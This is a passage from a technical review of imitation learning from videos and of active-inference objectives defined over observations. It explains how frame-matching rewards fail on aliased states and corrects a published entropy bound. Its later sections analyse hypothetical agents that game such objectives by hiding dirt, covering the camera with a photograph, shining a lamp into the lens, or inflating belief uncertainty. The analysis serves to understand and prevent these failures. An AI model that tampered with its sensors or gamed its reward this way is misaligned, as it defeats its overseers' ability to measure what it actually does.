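LAIfO had a higher average score than PatchAIL on nine of the 13 tasks and a lower one on the other four, but the differences were often smaller than the variation between runs. Its advantage in speed was clearer. On the 11 tasks where both methods reached 75 per cent of the expert's score, LAIfO needed between 15 and 90 per cent of PatchAIL's computing time. It also needed few demonstrations. With a single episode on Walker Run, it scored 612, against the expert's 640.

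LAIL beat V-MAIL on all 13 tasks. Theory alone would not predict this, because V-MAIL's summary can retain information from the start of an episode, while LAIL's stack of three frames cannot. Giammarino and colleagues point to the computational demands and instability of learning a model of the environment. Whatever the reason, a long memory cannot have helped much on these tasks.

All three algorithms now serve mainly as baselines, though no single method has replaced them. *Visual Imitation Learning with Calibrated Contrastive Representation* (2024) reports better results than PatchAIL's for the same training time. *Patch Policy* (2026) goes back to behaviour cloning and improves the image features by taking detailed ones from large pretrained vision networks. Others build general-purpose reward models for robots, such as Robometer, which *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning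 Generative Control Policies* (2026) cites. Some recent work still uses matching, but in new forms. For instance, *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (2026) uses the frames just before a new frame to determine which expert movements to compare it with.

### Right frames, wrong order

Other work starts from a single video and pairs its frames with the learner's. Optimal transport chooses the pairing that minimises the total distance between paired frames, and this minimum is the Wasserstein distance. Each learner frame then earns a reward that decreases as its distance from its partners grows. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how this fails when a task has subgoals that the learner must complete in order.

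Suppose the video has three frames, A, B and C. A learner that visits C, then B, then A can pair each of its frames with an identical frame of the video. The total distance is zero, the same as for a learner that visits A, B and C in order. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* warns of the same problem with reversed runs and runs at a different speed.

This is close to the aliasing in the cleaning example. The true reward depends on which subgoals the learner has already completed, and a picture of B does not show whether the learner completed A first. If the state includes this progress, one picture of B can come from several states. Huey and colleagues express the problem in terms of moments, saying that the reward for such a task is not a weighted sum of functions of single frames.

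Two older remedies restrict the pairing. Dynamic time warping, a technique from speech recognition, prevents the pairing from running backwards, but it lets any number of learner frames share one video frame. A learner can therefore wait at an intermediate subgoal for most of the episode with little penalty. TemporalOT allows a learner frame to match only video frames from about the same point in the run. This works if the learner and the video move at similar speeds. If they don't, it can reward a learner that moves slowly, gives every subgoal equal time and never finishes.

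Huey and colleagues instead reward ordered coverage, in a method called ORCA. It first turns the distance d between learner frame t and video frame j into a closeness score between 0 and 1:

P(t, j) = exp(−λ · d(t, j))

where λ sets how quickly closeness falls with distance. The coverage C(t, j) then measures how well the learner has completed the first j subgoals in order by time t:

C(t, j) = max{ C(t − 1, j), C(t, j − 1) · P(t, j) }

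The first term keeps credit the learner has already earned. The second multiplies the coverage of all earlier subgoals by the closeness to the current one, so reaching B earns little if A is still missing. At the first time step, only the second term applies, and for the first subgoal the coverage is the greatest closeness so far. If the video has n frames, the reward at time t is

C(t, n − 1) · P(t, n)

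The last factor uses only the current frame, so the learner must remain at the final subgoal to keep earning.

For the video A, B, C, let the closeness be 1 when the learner is at a subgoal and 0.1 when it is at another one. Three learners then receive these rewards:

| Learner's path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Optimal-transport distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 |
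| C, B, A | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| A, B, B | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.77 |

At step 2, both the forward and the reversed learner are at B. The forward learner has full coverage of A, so its coverage of B is 1 and its reward is 1 × 0.1 = 0.10. The reversed learner's coverage of A is only 0.1, so its reward is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A slower learner that takes two steps at A and two at B still earns a reward of 1 when it reaches C.

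### How much the sequence reward helped

Huey and colleagues tested ORCA on ten Meta-World tasks, using one video per task. To create a timing mismatch, they kept the first fifth of each video at normal speed and played the rest five to ten times as fast. The scores below are average returns as a fraction of the expert's, so a learner that finishes sooner than the expert can score above 1 on a task.

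| Reward | Average over ten tasks |
|---|---|
| Dynamic time warping | 0.01 |
| Optimal transport | 0.04 |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 |
| Hand-written subgoal tracker | 0.16 |
| ORCA alone | 0.49 |
| ORCA after training on TemporalOT | 0.50 |

ORCA scored about 4.5 times as much as the best frame-matching method and about three times as much as the subgoal tracker, a simple rule that moves on to the next frame once the current one is close enough. However, ORCA scored 0.00 on pushing a small cylinder to a target and 0.01 on basketball.

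In four tasks where a simulated humanoid had to move its arms without falling, average returns were 6.6 for TemporalOT, 43.3 for ORCA after training on TemporalOT, and 62.9 for ORCA alone. Besides using a video, Huey and colleagues trained a network on 9,038 images labelled with joint positions to measure distances between frames, and added a reward for staying upright.

Part of the failure of frame matching comes from the speeding-up, which distorts the target. Suppose a recording has 100 frames, and the test keeps the first 20 and speeds up the other 80 eightfold, leaving 10. The first fifth of the task now fills two-thirds of the video. A learner that matched these proportions would spend two-thirds of its time on the opening moves and earn a lower return, even if it did everything in the right order. With undistorted videos, ORCA averaged only 0.33 alone and 0.57 after initial training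 on TemporalOT.

One failure shows how much the reward depends on the images. In a task where the arm must grasp a stick and push a bottle with it, ORCA alone produced a policy that pushed the bottle without the stick. The arm starts near the stick, so the early subgoals already looked partly complete, and the policy could still collect most of the later reward without grasping it. Training on TemporalOT first fixed this by making the learner spend time on every subgoal.

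An ordered reward also cannot recover information that is missing from the whole video. ORCA's reward depends only on the video, and the vacuuming robot and the sweeping robot produce the same distribution of videos, so they receive the same distribution of ORCA rewards.

### Order or easier training?

In *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, Dong, Omori and Ross (2025) tried to separate the benefit of order from the benefit of a better distance measure. They compared optimal transport and TemporalOT with two simpler rules. One rewards closeness to the nearest expert state, regardless of when that state occurred. The other, segment matching, divides the demonstration into consecutive segments and compares each step of the learner with the corresponding segment.

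On nine Meta-World tasks, with two demonstrations and a learner that had to explore, the nearest-state rule never succeeded. Optimal transport succeeded in 44 per cent of episodes on average, segment matching in 46 per cent and TemporalOT in 50 per cent. Optimal transport ignores order, like the nearest-state rule, yet came within 6 percentage points of the best method. The results therefore support a weaker claim than Dong and colleagues' conclusion that temporal order is essential when the learner explores. The nearest-state rule probably failed for a likelier reason, which is that it lets a learner collect reward by staying near the start. Optimal transport discourages this because it matches a share of the learner's time to every part of the demonstration.

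Smoothing the segment-matching reward over neighbouring time steps raised the success rate by 2.9 points, to 49 per cent. That gain is larger than the 2.4-point gap between optimal transport and unsmoothed segment matching. Smoothing adds no information about hidden states, so it must have helped by making learning easier.

Order mattered less when the learner trained on a fixed dataset. Across nine locomotion datasets, with a well-tuned learning algorithm, the four rules had total scores of 752 to 759, while training on the true reward gave 796. As the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 20, the two rules that ignore order got worse and the other two did not. The benefit of order in these experiments cannot have come from resolving ambiguous sensor readings, because distances were measured between the states themselves.

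### When the expert's video looks different

In the comparisons so far, the expert and the learner have the same camera and scenery. Ramazzina, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, study what happens when lighting, colours or backgrounds differ. Both agents have the same states and dynamics but different observation channels, so matching images can penalise correct behaviour.

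Their remedy imitates an event camera, a sensor that registers changes in brightness instead of full images. For each pixel, it compares the logarithm of the brightness in two consecutive frames. The output is +1 if the value has risen by at least a threshold, −1 if it has fallen by at least that much, and 0 otherwise. If a pixel brightens from 100 to 120 in the expert's video and from 200 to 240 under the learner's stronger lamp, the change is ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18 in both. A motionless scene would produce only zeros, so the method shifts the earlier frame by one pixel to keep outlines visible. LAIfO then imitates the converted video.

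On control tasks with 100 expert episodes, the conversion helped most where the scenes differed most. The comparison method, C-LAIfO, learns features that ignore random changes in colour or brightness.

| What differs | C-LAIfO | Event-based LAIfO |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 441 | 858 |
| Floor | 123 | 603 |
| Everything | 203 | 898 |

The results were more mixed on a simulated robotic hand, where the learner also received a sparse task reward. The event-based method scored 177 against 118 when hammering under changed colours, but 111 against 150 when opening a door under changed lighting. The lower score in each pair averages four runs that differed widely, so neither gap is certain.

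Ramazzina and colleagues concede that their approach works poorly when the task depends on appearance. A red lamp and a green lamp of equal brightness produce the same events, so a robot that must stop at red could not tell them apart. The data-processing inequality also applies to the conversion. Converting both agents' videos removes misleading differences between the cameras, but it can also remove real differences in behaviour, and it cannot restore any that the camera missed.

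### What good scores say about aliasing

For a walking robot filmed from the side, one frame shows the position of each limb, two frames show roughly how fast each limb is moving, and three also show whether it is speeding up. Little else determines what happens next, so a short stack of frames nearly reveals the state. An imitator that matches the expert's stacks therefore cannot differ much from the expert in ways that matter.

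Giammarino and colleagues compared their image-based methods with similar methods that receive the true state, and found that using images reduced performance only marginally on average. They take this as a sign that their representation copes with partial observability. It also means that their benchmark contains little partial observability, so a high score there is weak evidence about how a method would perform on a robot whose camera cannot see part of the relevant state.

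Better scores can also come from easier optimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues learned a representation with the same type of model as V-MAIL but did not train the policy on imagined episodes, learning was about 30 per cent less data-efficient. In the Meta-World tests of Huey and colleagues, RoboCLIP, which compares whole videos, failed on every task. It gives a reward only at the last step, whereas ORCA gives one at every step. Access to the sequence was evidently not enough without a signal from which the policy could learn.

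### A direct test

Testing the theory requires an experiment that varies how much the sensor hides while keeping the quality of the observation match fixed. As a small example, suppose the cleaning robot's camera can also produce a third kind of picture, which shows a lump and appears only in state H, with probability q. Otherwise, H looks clean. The observability constant κ of this camera is q, so the experimenter can set it directly.

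Suppose the expert has its usual shares of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10 in C, H and V, the reward is 1 for a clean room, and γ is 0.99. Every learner is allowed an observation TV of 0.05. If all occupancies are reachable, the worst cases are:

| q | Largest state TV | Lowest return (expert: 85) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 35 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

These are limits, and training might rarely produce learners this bad. To measure how often it does, an experimenter could train many learners for each q from different random starts, stop each one when its observation TV reaches 0.05, and log its true state occupancy and return. Stopping after a fixed number of training steps would confuse the comparison, because a learner with a worse camera might match the observations less well.

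With only three kinds of picture, one can measure the observation TV by counting how often each kind appears. With realistic images, a classifier that identifies the agent correctly in 52.5 per cent of new frames shows that the TV is at least 0.05. A weak classifier may miss a larger difference, but a simulator that renders images from a small known set of scenes avoids this problem.

The experiment must also separate aliasing from difficulties in learning. One option is to score the same learners on a second reward, for having no visible dirt. The camera determines this reward at every q, so the loss can never exceed 5 points. If the return for a clean room falls as q falls while the return for no visible dirt holds steady, poor control is unlikely to explain the drop. Another option is to let the policy see the true state and restrict only the reward to images, as Huey and colleagues do.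 This works for testing frame matching, but not for testing the guarantee for histories, which requires both agents to act on their histories alone.

A further experiment would compare learners trained to match single frames, short stacks of frames, and full histories with actions. In the version of the task where vacuuming and sweeping produce the same videos, only the action records can distinguish the two. If learners that matched stacks did as well there as those that matched full histories, something other than the matched information would have to explain the result.

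None of the experiments described in this section combines these measurements. They report returns or success rates, and they vary the algorithm, the timing or the scenery. None varies how much a sensor hides while holding the observation match fixed. Among the earlier studies, Zhang and colleagues varied the policy's inputs in their highway test. The simulated recommender of Tennenholtz and colleagues comes closest, because its learner did well on the imitation objective while its true return collapsed. However, the mix of users varied between the recordings and the learner's environment, while the recordings always hid the same features.

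## Goals stated as target distributions over observations

An imitator takes its target from an expert's recordings. A designer can instead specify how often each observation should appear and leave the agent to find behaviour that produces those frequencies. For example, the cleaning robot's owner might want 90 per cent of its pictures to look clean and 10 per cent to look dirty.

A written target narrows the robot's behaviour less than recordings of an expert do. The expert did the job, so at least one way of producing the right pictures also does the job. The recordings may also include the expert's actions and the order of the pictures, which can rule out learners that hide dirt. The owner's two percentages include no actions or order. Any split of the 90 per cent between a clean room (C) and dirt under the rug (H) meets the target, so the split depends on whatever else the training favours.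 If pushing dirt under the rug takes one minute and carrying it to the bin takes five, a robot trained to work quickly will probably use the rug.

### Two kinds of risk in active inference

In active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, goals are probability distributions. An agent has a model of its environment, usually a POMDP, and a distribution that gives high probability to whatever it prefers. The agent predicts what each plan would lead to and favours plans with a low "expected free energy".

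For a plan π, let d_π(s) be the predicted probability of hidden state s at some future time, and m_π(o) the predicted probability of observation o. Let d\*(s) and m\*(o) be the preferred probabilities. The entropy of a distribution p, which measures how spread out it is, is H(p) = −Σ p · log p. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, define the expected free energy as follows, if we leave out the terms for learning the model:

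G(π) = KL(d_π, d\*) + Σₛ d_π(s) · H(O(· | s))

The first term, the risk over states, measures how far the predicted states are from the preferred ones. The second, the ambiguity, is the average entropy of the sensor's readings in the states the agent expects to visit. An agent in a dark room can reduce the ambiguity by switching on a light.

A second version of the formula replaces the first term with KL(m_π, m\*), the risk over outcomes, where outcomes are observations. By the chain rule for KL, the risk over states equals the risk over outcomes plus the hidden term, with the designer's target replacing the expert. Da Costa and colleagues take the hidden term to be approximately zero, which assumes no aliasing between the plan and the target.

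Suppose the owner's target is the state occupancy of the expert cleaning robot, and the robot considers a plan that leads to the state occupancy of the rug-stuffing robot. Both occupancies give the same distribution of pictures, so the risk over outcomes is 0. The risk over states is 2.0 nats, and the approximation omits all of it.

Da Costa and colleagues describe the dropped term as the divergence between the "predicted and true posterior". The "true posterior" here is d\*(s | o), the probabilities of the states that the owner would like to find behind each picture. Despite the wording, then, the term is not an error of inference that a better model would remove. A robot that correctly infers, with certainty, that it has pushed the dirt under the rug still has a hidden term of 2.0 nats.

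### Why state preferences over outcomes?

Proponents have practical reasons for defining goals over outcomes. Da Costa and colleagues recommend it when the agent does not know the model, or when its list of hidden states changes as it learns. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) adds the case where one can say which outcomes one prefers but not which causes. An engineer cannot assign a probability to "dirt under the rug" if the robot's model has no such state. In that case, however, nobody can check whether the hidden term is small. Software has also reinforced the habit. Da Costa and colleagues report that the standard simulation routine at the time used risk over outcomes.

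Preferences over outcomes are harmless if the outcome is the thing that matters, as with the measurable rewards discussed earlier. In one simulation by Friston and colleagues, a rat looks for food in a T-shaped maze and can get a foot-shock instead. The food and the shock are themselves outcomes, so a shock that the rat feels can't count as food, whatever the hidden state. Food has a cost of −2 and a shock has a cost of 2. A cost here is a negative log probability, so the rat's target makes food e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as a shock.

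The biological argument for active inference is less clear on this point. Da Costa and colleagues say that organisms must keep their sensations within a hospitable range, and give a body temperature of around 37°C as an example of an inborn preference. But survival depends on the animal's actual temperature. If its nerves always signalled 37°C, its observations would match its preferences perfectly even if it were freezing.

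### Later versions of the theory

*Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the target assumes the same sensor as the agent's model, risk over states plus ambiguity is an upper bound on risk over outcomes plus ambiguity. This is the data-processing inequality with ambiguity added to both sides.

They also show that a designer who assumes this sensor cannot choose the preferred outcomes freely. In their example, a sensor identifies one of two states correctly 60 per cent of the time, and the designer wants the first reading 80 per cent of the time. Solving for the preferred state probabilities gives 2 and −1, which are not probabilities. The agent cannot get the first reading more than 60 per cent of the time, even if it is always in the first state. Its risk over outcomes is then 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.10 nats, and no plan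 can lower it unless the sensor changes.

More recent papers still differ on which version is standard. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) puts the preferences on states and calls the version with observations an "alternative". *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) also gives risk over states as the standard formula. By contrast, *Normative active inference* (2025) defines risk over outcomes. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) uses risk over states for fully observable problems, but for POMDPs it combines the value of information with the log probability of preferred observations.

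*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) describes a similar convention, with preferences over observations in partially observable problems and over states in fully observable ones. This puts preferences on observations in the case where the choice matters, because the two risks are equal when the agent sees the state. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) allows separate preferences over states and observations. The owner could then penalise dirt under the rug even when the picture looks clean, provided the robot's model includes that dirt.

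An active inference agent also need not reproduce its target distribution over time. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) simulated an agent on a grid of 25 cells with two food sources. The agent sees its location and energy, but can tell whether a source has food only by standing on it. Its target is uniform over all combinations of location and energy, except that running out of energy has a low probability. The agent settled near one food source instead of spreading its visits over the whole grid. As Mylonas and Moreno-Bote made its choices less random, the entropy of its visits fell from 2.7 to 0.7 nats. Visiting all 25 cells equally would give 3.2 nats, and dividing time equally between two cells would give about 0.7 nats.

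The formula computes risk one move at a time. Each move leads to a known cell and every cell is equally preferred, so touring the grid has no advantage over staying put. Staying near food keeps the agent alive and lowers ambiguity, because the food sensor is informative only there. A designer who wants particular long-run frequencies has to compare the target with the agent's occupancy, which measures its visits over time.

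### Spreading observations evenly

Using the uniform distribution as the target requires no knowledge of the task, and researchers use it to make agents explore before they have a reward. If there are N states and d is the state occupancy, then KL(d, uniform) = log N − H(d), so matching the uniform distribution as closely as possible means maximising the entropy of d. When the states are hidden, an obvious substitute is to maximise the entropy of the observations.

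Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs*, study how good this substitute is. In the worst case it is useless. If every state produces the same observation, every policy has an observation entropy of zero, including a policy that never moves. Their Theorem 4.2 gives a guarantee for better sensors:

H(d) ≥ H(m) − Σₛ d(s) · H(O(· | s))

The last sum is the same quantity as the ambiguity in active inference. To prove the theorem, note that m(o) is a sum over all states, so it is at least as large as the contribution of any single state:

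m(o) ≥ d(s) · O(o | s)

Taking negative logarithms reverses the inequality:

−log m(o) ≤ −log d(s) − log O(o | s)

Averaging both sides over the joint distribution of states and observations turns the left side into H(m) and the right side into H(d) plus the ambiguity. Subtracting the ambiguity from both sides gives the theorem.

With a noiseless sensor the ambiguity is zero, so the state entropy is at least as large as the observation entropy. Suppose a robot with the original cleaning camera makes its pictures look clean half the time and dirty half the time. The observation entropy is then ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, the most this camera allows, so the state entropy is at least 0.69, out of a maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for three states. Matching a more specific target does not give this guarantee. But the guarantee doesn't ensure that the robot visits any particular state. For example, a robot that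 divides its time between C and V (visible dirt) can meet the bound without ever looking under the rug.

The guarantee is weak if the sensor is noisy. A sensor that gives random readings, whatever the state, has the highest possible observation entropy, but its ambiguity is equally high. The theorem then guarantees only that the state entropy is at least zero, and a robot that stands still can have the highest score.

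### An error in the spectral bound

Theorem 4.1 in the same paper is meant to limit how much state entropy the observations can miss:

H(d) − H(m) ≤ log σ

Here σ is the channel's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The bound is wrong as printed. Suppose an agent visits n states equally often and all of them produce the same observation. The state entropy is log n and the observation entropy is 0, so the gap is log n. The channel is a single column of n ones, so σ = √n and the printed bound is ½ log n. With 100 states, the gap is 4.6 nats, which exceeds the printed bound of 2.3 nats.

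The proof mistakenly drops a factor of 2 from the Rényi entropy of order 2, another measure of spread. The paper defines this entropy as −log Σ p², which equals 2 · log(1/‖p‖). Restoring the factor doubles the bound to 2 log σ, which is exactly log n in the example. The doubled bound is true for every channel, but the last step of the printed proof covers only agents that spend almost all their time in one state. A complete proof needs another tool, such as the Riesz–Thorin interpolation theorem.

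The data-processing inequality gives a bound that is easier to interpret. Let k(o) = Σₛ O(o | s), which for a noiseless sensor is the number of states that produce o. Compare the agent with another that spreads its time evenly over all N states. The KL divergence between their states is log N − H(d), and the divergence between their observations is log N − H(m) − Σₒ m(o) · log k(o). The second cannot exceed the first, so

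H(d) − H(m) ≤ Σₒ m(o) · log k(o)

The amount of hidden-state entropy that can be missing from the observations therefore depends on how many states produce each observation. In the example with n states and one observation, the upper bound on this amount is also log n.

### Experiments with observations and beliefs

Zamboni and colleagues tested the method on small grids, with 16 runs for each setting. When the sensor reported the agent's position with little noise, maximising observation entropy spread the agent's visits almost as well as maximising state entropy directly. When the sensor was noisier, the agent still maximised its observation entropy, but its state entropy was much lower than that of the agent trained on true states.

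In a third test, the sensor was nearly random in one part of the grid and nearly exact in another. Adding a penalty for unreliable observations made the agent visit the reliable part more often and reduced the gap. The paper derives this penalty in Corollary 5.2, but the derivation treats Theorem 4.1, an upper bound, as a lower bound, so the experiment is the better reason to use the penalty.

*How to Explore with Belief* (Zamboni, Cirino et al., 2024) starts with a case where varied observations are clearly a poor substitute for varied states. A rescue robot has to cover unknown ground to find an injured person. If its goal is varied observations, it can meet that goal by staying where it is and turning its camera in every direction. The paper's alternative is to compute the robot's belief about its state at each step, draw a state from that belief and maximise the entropy of the states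 drawn.

This lets the agent raise its score by becoming less certain of where it is, a new loophole that Zamboni and colleagues call hallucination. Suppose a robot stands still on a grid of 25 cells but cannot tell which cell it is in. States drawn from its belief will be spread over the whole grid, as if it had visited every cell. To discourage this, the method subtracts a penalty proportional to the entropy of the beliefs.

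The experiments included a grid of 36 cells divided into four identical rooms, with a sensor that reports only the room. Spending equal time in each room gives an observation entropy of ln 4 ≈ 1.4 nats. With nine cells per room, these readings are consistent with any state entropy from 1.4 to 3.6 nats. Another sensor reported only which half of the grid the agent was in. Maximising observation entropy became much less effective as the sensors got worse, while the belief-based methods remained effective. The version with the penalty always either learned faster or reached a higher state entropy than the one without it. It was also less affected by random errors that the researchers added to the beliefs.

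The belief-based method still depends on a model of the hidden states. Zamboni and colleagues assume that the agent can compute approximate beliefs, and do not learn how to compute them from the observations. If the model leaves out the space under the rug, the belief will too.

### When the agent can change its sensor

So far we have assumed that the channel is fixed. But an agent that can move its camera or cover the lens can get the observations it wants by changing the sensor instead. If the hidden state includes the sensor's condition, such as the direction of a camera that the robot can aim, the channel is fixed again but has more rows.

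Suppose the cleaning robot's room has no rug, so the room is either clean or visibly dirty and the camera always shows which. The observability constant κ is 1. Now give the robot a photograph of a tidy floor that it can fix in front of the lens:

| Room | Lens | "looks clean" | "looks dirty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clear | 1 | 0 |
| Dirty | clear | 0 | 1 |
| Clean | photograph | 1 | 0 |
| Dirty | photograph | 1 | 0 |

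Three rows are now identical, so κ drops to 0. Tampering is therefore a form of aliasing in which the agent's own abilities add states to the aliased set. Without the photograph, a target of 90 per cent clean-looking pictures fully determines the room's condition, and with γ = 0.99 the return for a clean room is 90. With the photograph, the robot can divide that 90 per cent among the three identical rows in any way, so it can meet the target exactly while the room is always dirty and the return is 0.

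The ambiguity term in active inference can favour tampering. Suppose the clear camera misreads the room 5 per cent of the time, and the target is 95 per cent clean-looking pictures, which is what a permanently clean room produces. A robot that keeps the room clean has zero risk over outcomes and an ambiguity of 0.20 nats. A robot that uses the photograph always gets clean-looking pictures, so its risk is ln(1/0.95) ≈ 0.05 nats and its ambiguity is zero. Its expected free energy is therefore 0.05 nats, compared with 0.20 nats for the robot that cleans.

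Active inference favors actions that provide information, but this discourages the robot from blocking its camera only while it is uncertain about the room. In this example, the robot that cleans is already certain that the room is clean, so a clear camera has no information value to offset the penalty for its misreadings.

Measuring risk over states reverses the ranking if the robot's model includes the photograph. If the owner gives a preferred probability of 0.99 to a clean room with a clear lens and 0.01 to everything else, using the photograph has a risk of at least ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. Cleaning has a risk of 0.01 nats and an ambiguity of 0.20 nats. But the model's builder must have thought of the photograph, or of a general state for a tampered lens.

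Tampering becomes even more attractive when no honest behaviour can reach the target. In Champion and colleagues' example, the agent could get the first reading at most 60 per cent of the time, which left a risk of 0.10 nats. If it rigs the sensor to give the first reading 80 per cent of the time in every state, the risk falls to zero and the ambiguity falls from 0.67 to 0.50 nats.

### What a target distribution guards against

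Reward hacking occurs when an agent gets a high score in a way the designer did not intend. Often the agent pushes a measurement far beyond its normal range. Suppose a designer rewards the cleaning robot for bright pictures, because clean floors reflect more light. The robot can then shine a lamp into the lens and get a higher score than any clean floor would give.

A target distribution over brightness prevents this. If the target gives the lamp's brightness a probability of 1 in 10,000, a robot that always uses the lamp has a KL divergence of ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats from the target. A robot whose pictures match the target distribution has a divergence of zero, the minimum, so it gains nothing by making them brighter. This is the main advantage of a target over a score.

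The protection depends on comparing whole distributions. Some versions of active inference separate out an "extrinsic value", the average log probability of the outcomes under the target, which on its own is an ordinary score to maximise. If the target is 90 per cent clean-looking pictures, an agent that matches it scores −0.33, while an agent whose pictures always look clean scores −0.11. An agent that maximises this score will therefore make every picture look clean. Minimising the KL divergence instead leads to matching the target, because the divergence is 0 for the first agent and 0.11 for the second.

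The same feature penalises a robot for doing better than the target. If it always keeps the room clean, its divergence is 0.11 nats, which it can reduce to zero by leaving dirt in view a tenth of the time. The owner can shrink this penalty by raising the target from 90 to 99 per cent, but that also weakens the protection against a robot that keeps the photograph permanently over its lens, whose divergence falls from 0.11 nats to 0.01. As the target distribution puts more of its probability on one observation, matching it becomes more like maximising a score.

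A robot can match a target distribution over observations without keeping the room in the intended state. If the target is a tidy floor 90 per cent of the time and a dirty floor 10 per cent of the time, the robot could show its camera photographs in those proportions. Its observations would then match the target exactly, whatever the room was like. Pushing dirt under a rug could also produce the right frequencies, without tampering with the camera.

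To block these routes, the owner needs more than the distribution of pictures. The owner can record the robot's actions and forbid those that cover the lens, but this only blocks the methods of tampering that the owner has thought of. The owner can also put a second camera on the ceiling, out of the robot's reach, and set a joint target for both cameras. If the robot covers only the first camera in a dirty room, the first picture looks clean and the second looks dirty, and the target can give that combination zero probability. But the second camera can't reveal dirt under a rug, and if the robot learns to climb, it can cover both lenses.
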